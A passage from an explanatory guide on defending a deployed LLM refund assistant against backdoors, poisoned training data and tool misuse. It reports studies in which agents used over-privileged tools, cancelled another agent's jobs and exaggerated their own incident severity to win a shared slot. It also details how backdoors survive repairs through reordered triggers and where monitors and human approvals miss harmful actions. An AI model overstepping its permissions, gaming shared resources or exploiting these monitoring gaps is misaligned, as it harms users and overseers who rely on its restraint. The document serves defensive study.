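Blocking the shared features while a model trained on poisoned data held the success rate of a backdoor that disabled refusals to 3 per cent, compared with 95 per cent without blocking. This kept the backdoor from forming rather than removing an existing one, so the company would have to do it in every round of fine-tuning. It also doesn't always work. In one Gemma model, it only reduced the rate of harmful advice from 32 to 29 per cent.

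Unlearning trains or edits a model to stop a specific behaviour, and it works best when the defender knows the trigger. In Khilar's experiments, a small edit based on the recovered token removed the backdoor, while every alternative Khilar tried failed. Restoring the original values of all the weights in which the method had found the trigger left the backdoor working 97 per cent of the time, so other weights evidently help to sustain it too.

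*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a known backdoor and then removing it, in the hope that an unknown one will disappear too. The shared features that Mahmoud and colleagues found make this plausible. But they also found backdoors that relied less on those features, and such backdoors might survive.

Removing the parts of a network that respond to a trigger can damage normal abilities. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that, in models with language-switching triggers, the attention heads that processed the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally determine the output language. Kulumba and colleagues similarly found that the corruption that stopped their trigger also impaired the model.

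The most dependable repair is to return to a saved copy from before the tampering, because this removes everything the model learned afterwards. The company needs to know when the tampering happened, which is another reason to keep dated records of its data and models. If the contractor's tickets are to blame, the company can start again from the downloaded model and fine-tune it without them. That costs little more than an ordinary quarterly update, so the company has no good reason to try to repair the poisoned version.

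If the poison was in the original pretraining data, only the developer can retrain the model from scratch. Retraining still fails if the new corpus contains enough of the poison. In practice, the company's option is to switch to a different model, preferably one that another developer trained on a different corpus.

### Testing whether a repair worked

A repair can disable the exact trigger but leave close variants working. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could activate backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. In the model that Kulumba and colleagues studied, four of the five other orders of the three Latin words worked at least 96 per cent of the time, and the fifth, full reversal, worked 70 per cent of the time. The company should therefore test partial,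 reordered and reworded triggers in different parts of the input, with the assistant's real tools connected to a dummy payment service.

Some backdoors need more elaborate tests. *Lethe* (2025), a study of backdoor removal, describes triggers based on a topic or writing style, and others that activate only when several pieces appear in different parts of the prompt. If the company tested each piece separately, it would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

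Every test should also run on the model from before the repair. If the old version doesn't misbehave on a test, a clean result from the repaired version is no evidence that the repair worked. The tests should record any unexpected action, not just the original payload, because later training can attach a different payload to an old trigger. The company should also repeat its usual billing and refusal tests, because the repair could make the assistant refuse legitimate refunds.

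Scanning a model again after a repair doesn't reliably show whether the repair worked. One of Khilar's models had lost its backdoor completely, yet the scanning method still ranked a token from the trigger first, so a flag after a repair doesn't prove that the repair failed. A clean result is also weak evidence that it succeeded, particularly if the repair trained the model to reduce the signals that the scanner measures.

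If the company never found the trigger, it can't test the repair directly. It can instead plant several harmless backdoors with different kinds of trigger in a spare copy, then apply the same repair to that copy. If any of the backdoors survive, the repair isn't good enough. Even if none do, returning to a trusted copy is better if one exists. The company should also repeat the tests after the next round of fine-tuning, because further training can bring back a behaviour that seemed to be gone.

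## Limiting what the deployed model can do

No scan or repair can guarantee that the refund assistant has no backdoor. But whatever makes the assistant misbehave, it can do harm only through tool calls that its permissions allow or text that somebody reads. For example, a payment service that enforces the $100 limit will reject a $400 refund, provided that the assistant can't change the limit.

### The choices for the refund assistant

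Every limit costs something in usefulness or delay.

| Limit | How the company could apply it | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller or narrower model | Choose a model that can explain invoices but is poor at hacking and persuasion | More misunderstood questions, so more work for staff |
| Topic filter | Have a separate classifier pass only billing messages to the assistant | Some customers with oddly worded billing questions have to wait for staff |
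| Fewer tools | Disconnect the function that changes bank details | Staff make those changes |
| Fixed input formats | Let the refund tool accept an invoice number and one of three reasons, but no amount | The company has to write and maintain the rules |
| Spending limits | Cap refunds per invoice, per customer and per day | Honest customers wait when the assistant reaches a cap |
| Human approval | Have staff confirm the larger refunds | Staff time, and a wait of minutes or hours |
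| Isolation | Run the assistant where it can reach only its own tools, and clear its memory after each conversation | Returning customers have to repeat themselves |
| Logging | Record every message, tool call and result on a separate system | Storage, and another copy of customers' data to protect |
| Reversal | Hold each refund for 24 hours before sending the money | Every customer waits a day |

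The fixed input format probably offers the most protection for its cost. The company's purpose statement allows refunds for only three kinds of mistaken charge, all of which appear in its billing records, so the refund software can check the reason for a refund against those records and calculate the amount. If the records are right, even a working backdoor could only trigger refunds that the company already owes.

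Spending limits reduce the loss when those rules contain mistakes. Fifty fraudulent accounts with 12 invoices each could collect up to $60,000 in refunds without exceeding $100 on any invoice. A cap of $200 per customer per month would reduce that to $10,000 in the first month. The payment service has to check the running total and record the new refund in a single step, or two requests that arrive together could both be approved and exceed the cap. A daily cap for the whole assistant would limit the loss further, but a fraud ring could use it up by noon and leave honest customers waiting for refunds.

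A topic filter is weaker because a backdoor's trigger could be part of an ordinary billing complaint, which the filter would let through. The filter does still work if the model is poisoned, unlike the prompt instructions that researchers tried with OffTopicEval, but if it rejected 1 per cent of legitimate questions, about 100 customers a day would have to wait for staff.

Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, recommend that hospitals combine several independent layers of protection, so that the failure of one doesn't compromise the whole system. They don't test this design, but a simple calculation supports it. If a harmful action has a 10 per cent chance of getting past each of two checks, and the failures are independent, it has a 1 per cent chance of getting past both. The failures aren't independent if one stolen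 administrator password can switch off both checks.

### Disconnecting a tool or trusting the model to avoid it

Deployers often leave a powerful tool connected and rely on the model to choose a narrower one. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make that choice. In each of 544 simulated scenarios, a model had six tools that could complete the task, three with low privileges and three with more access than the task required. The first call to each low-privilege tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a retry would succeed. The researchers counted a model as over-privileged if it used a high-privilege tool within five turns while it still had a low-privilege one left to try.

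Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B (64.9 per cent) and Llama-3.1-8B (55.9 per cent), had the highest rates. A company that chooses a small model to reduce dangerous skills may therefore get one that is worse at choosing tools.

Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A test in which every tool worked would have missed most of these failures. The refund assistant's tests should therefore include a temporary billing outage.

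General safety training didn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. After one such course, Qwen2.5-7B's score for carrying out harmful tasks fell from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but its rate of over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. This is unsurprising because the tasks in Yang and colleagues' tool-use test were harmless, so the model had nothing to refuse. Instructions in the prompt to prefer low privileges reduced the rate, but by less once tools began to fail.

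The researchers then trained models specifically for this, first by fine-tuning them on 1,994 worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. The main reward was 1 for finishing with low-privilege tools alone, 0.3 for trying all of those tools before using a stronger one, and −1 for using a stronger one too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9 to 27.0 per cent, and its scores on three general tests changed by less than one point. The smaller Qwen3-4B still had a rate of 39.7 per cent and lost 3.3 points on a test of tool choice.

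The improvement may be smaller in practice. In both the training and the test, a low-privilege tool always worked on the second call, so the models may have partly learned that retrying works in this simulation. The remaining 27 per cent is also far too high for a tool that can redirect money. The refund assistant never needs to change bank details, so disconnecting that function is better than training the model not to use it.

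### A permission is not an authorisation

An agent can also misuse tools that have to stay connected. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user and removed another customer from a waiting list. The booking system allowed the change, but the user hadn't approved it and the assistant couldn't reverse it.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) defines a violation as an action that changes something and that the software permits, but that the agent's instructions do not assign to it. An agent's permissions are often broader than its assignment because organisations grant permissions by role and rarely change them, while assignments can change every hour.

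In Kanchi's main experiment, two copies of the same model each prepared a software release on a shared system. Each could cancel the other's jobs but was assigned only its own release. Kanchi varied whether a copy's reward depended on beating the other, whether its list of possible actions included interfering, and whether the list stated what interfering would achieve. Three models ran 52 episodes in each condition.

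When Kanchi combined competition, a listed action and a stated consequence, GLM-5 interfered in 18 of 52 episodes, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 52. None of them interfered when the action wasn't on the list, although the tool for it was still available. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in a combined 100 episodes, but their reasons mostly concerned harm and fairness, not whose job it was. Leaving an action off the list is an easy precaution, but it doesn't block the action, and Kanchi tested it only in simulations with ordinary models, not poisoned ones.

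Kanchi also tried two defences in a simulated queue of security incidents, where each agent had one incident to resolve. In one, a rule-based monitor refused any call that named a resource assigned to the other agent. In the other, a smaller language model judged each call before it ran. Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 27 of 40 episodes and DeepSeek in 24. The other agent missed a deadline it could have met in 15 episodes with Claude and 14 with DeepSeek. Both defences stopped all the interference and reduced these missed deadlines to at most one in 40 episodes. The monitor was certain to stop the interference because it refused exactly what the experiment counted as interference. It added no delay, while the model judge made 10 to 30 checks per episode at a median of 0.82 seconds each.

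The monitor looks up the assignment before each call, which is almost the same as reissuing permissions for every task, an approach Kanchi considers impractical. For the refund assistant, the assignment is the logged-in customer, so the invoice tool should take the customer's identity from the login, never from the model. The assistant then can't open another firm's invoice, whatever invoice number it supplies.

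### Checking each call against the request

A tool call can stay within the assistant's assignment and still not be what the customer wanted. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, distinguish three kinds of misaligned action. An agent may pick the wrong tool, such as sending someone $30 when the user asked to request $30 from them. It may use the wrong values, such as $300 instead of $30. Or it may act on one reading of a vague instruction, such as paying a bill when the user only said to "handle" it.

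Their software, ProvenanceGuard, has a language model check for each kind before a call runs. The model first checks whether the tool suits the step the agent says it is working on. It then checks whether each value in the call has a source in the user's request or an earlier tool result. The source doesn't have to contain the exact figure, so two months' rent at $850 supports a payment of $1,700. Finally, the model checks whether the context leaves only one reasonable action. The agent's proposal is hidden during this last check so that the model won't look for reasons to agree with it. ProvenanceGuard blocks the call if any check fails.

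She and her colleagues compared this with asking a model a single question about whether the action was misaligned. They used two sets of recorded agent runs and averaged the results over 11 checking models.

| Result | Runs | Single question | ProvenanceGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed misaligned runs, mostly with vague requests | 148 | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Missed misaligned runs in office tasks | 62 | 32.4% | 18.7% |
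| Stopped successful runs in office tasks | 326 | 31.2% | 13.0% |
| Stopped aligned runs from the set with vague requests | 34 | 10.9% | 14.5% |

The method is clearly better at detecting when an agent should have asked for clarification. It still missed nearly a fifth of the bad office runs. The last row covers too few runs to show whether the method causes more unnecessary interruptions. It cost about 1.1 cents per run on average, or $110 a day for 10,000 similar conversations. The delay averaged 2.9 seconds with a fast commercial model and 7.5 seconds with a small model on the researchers' own machine.

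She and her colleagues designed the method for honest mistakes, and an attacker could exploit several of its features. It accepts the user's message as a source, so a customer could justify a $90 refund by falsely claiming a $90 overcharge. The company should accept only its billing records as a source for amounts. The method also relies on the assistant's own plan, which a backdoor could have corrupted. It skips tools that only read data, so it wouldn't stop the assistant from opening records it doesn't need. If the checking model comes from the same developer as the assistant, it could have the same backdoor.

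### Checking answers against known facts

An assistant can also do harm through its answers, without calling any tool. A narrow purpose makes those answers easier to check because they concern a limited set of facts. Alber and colleagues demonstrated this for medicine in a January 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*.

Researchers at the medical centre NYU Langone first poisoned a model's training data with false medical articles. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that they added 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 per cent), and that harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8 per cent. According to NYU Langone, common medical benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models.

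The researchers then compared models' answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Hackaday's *Examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025) explains that the system marks any claim it can't verify in the graph as possible misinformation. In a test on 1,000 passages, it caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful ones. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the system's F1 score, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct, as 85.7 per cent. These figures imply that about 80 per cent of its flags were correct.

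About one harmful passage in twelve got through, and one flag in five was a false alarm. If harmful answers are rarer in ordinary use than in the test, a larger share of the flags will be false. An outdated graph will also flag sound new findings. Checking individual claims won't catch an answer that contains only true statements but omits a warning the patient needs.

Software can compare every amount and date in a refund assistant's reply with the customer's invoices, and pass the reply to staff if any don't match. A general-purpose assistant can't have a similar check for everything it might say, because no database covers every subject.

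### Approvals given without checking

For actions that software can't judge, deployers often rely on human approval. Joint guidance on AI agents from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies (2026) advises keeping human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. But people approve many requests they should refuse.

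In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers each to approve or deny 12 requests from an agent. Half the requests broke the user's rules. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens, with 20 volunteers per screen.

| What the screen showed | Approved unsafe requests | Approved legitimate requests | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
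| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The inputs, the user's rules and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information. The last screen's advantage over the full log could be due to chance, since the adjusted difference ranged from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

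Some of these requests looked harmless because the problem lay in an earlier step. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to object.

Approval may work less well in everyday use, where nearly every request is legitimate and reviewers start to approve out of habit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision.

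Letting users write their own rules isn't a good substitute. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking people about each action, in an initial sample of 94 participants. People who had written rules also approved 66.8 per cent of the overreaching actions that still reached them, compared with 40.3 per cent for people without rules. The two groups saw different mixes of actions, so the higher approval rate may not mean that writing rules made people less careful.

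A company can reserve human review for the requests that need it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be reversed. Software refuses the most dangerous actions, allows the safest and sends the rest to a person. The accounting company could refuse all changes to bank details, allow refunds up to $50 and have staff review larger ones up to $100. At 33 seconds each, reviewing 300 refunds a day would take almost three hours, while reviewing only the 40 largest would take 22 minutes.

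### Harm within the permitted scope

Kanchi's incident queue also shows that a monitor can't stop some harmful actions that agents are allowed to take. Agents competed for a shared slot that went to the most severe incident, and each agent was allowed to set its own incident's severity. Some exaggerated it, and neither defence blocked this because the agent was changing only its own incident. In one episode, the exaggeration made the other agent miss its deadline.

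The refund assistant could do something similar by telling customers who are owed money that they aren't. It would make no payment, its tools would work normally, and every figure in its reply may be correct. Biased advice, such as always recommending the most expensive plan, is just as hard to catch in a single conversation. The company would have to compare many conversations, for example by checking how often the assistant refuses refunds to customers whose invoices contain the same mistake.

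Code is a harder case because the permission an assistant needs to write software also lets it write software with a hidden flaw. ProvenanceGuard can't assess generated code. The deployer still needs code review and security tests, and should run new code where it can't reach passwords or customers' data. A subtle flaw may pass all of these checks.

### Responding to a suspected compromise

The company should decide in advance who can shut the assistant down. UK government advice reprinted by New Business recommends that response plans cover agent failures, misuse and loss of control. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* (2026), written for cyber attacks in general, recommends automated responses that are approved beforehand, narrow and reversible. For example, the payment service could stop accepting the assistant's requests if refunds in one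 hour reached three times the usual total.

If that alarm goes off, the company should first cancel the assistant's credentials at the payment service and the other tools. Telling the assistant to stop isn't enough, since it may not obey. Staff can take over the conversations, and the 24-hour hold gives them time to cancel suspicious refunds.

Before anyone restarts or cleans the system, the company should copy the logs, the model's weights, the system prompt, any stored memory and the documents the assistant had read. A restart could erase the text that caused the problem. The logs are also more trustworthy if the assistant never had permission to change them.

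Testers can then replay the suspicious conversations on an isolated copy with a dummy payment service. If the misbehaviour occurs in 5 per cent of replays, testers need about 60 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. They can narrow down the source by changing one component at a time.

| What testers find | Where to look first |
| --- | --- |
| The deployed weights don't match the recorded hash | Access to the company's servers and storage |
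| The behaviour stops when they remove a note or help article | Text planted in what the assistant reads |
| Last quarter's version doesn't do it | The newest tickets and the training software |
| The downloaded model does it before any fine-tuning | The original developer's data, or a doctored download |

None of these results is conclusive. A note might contain instructions that would mislead any model, or it might contain the trigger for a backdoor. Testers can try the same note on another developer's model. If only the company's model misbehaves, a backdoor becomes more likely.

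If the evidence points to the tickets, the company can use its provenance records to find everything the same customer, employee or contractor supplied. It should also keep conversations from the incident period out of the next round of fine-tuning until someone has reviewed them.

The company can then restore an earlier version of the model, along with trusted copies of the prompt, documents and software, and issue new credentials. The Australian guidance recommends backups that are recent, tested and protected from unauthorised changes. But the most recent backup may already contain the backdoor, so testers should replay the incident on each version before choosing one. The restored assistant can start by only answering questions, then issue refunds with staff approval, and return to its normal limits once its logs show no further problems.
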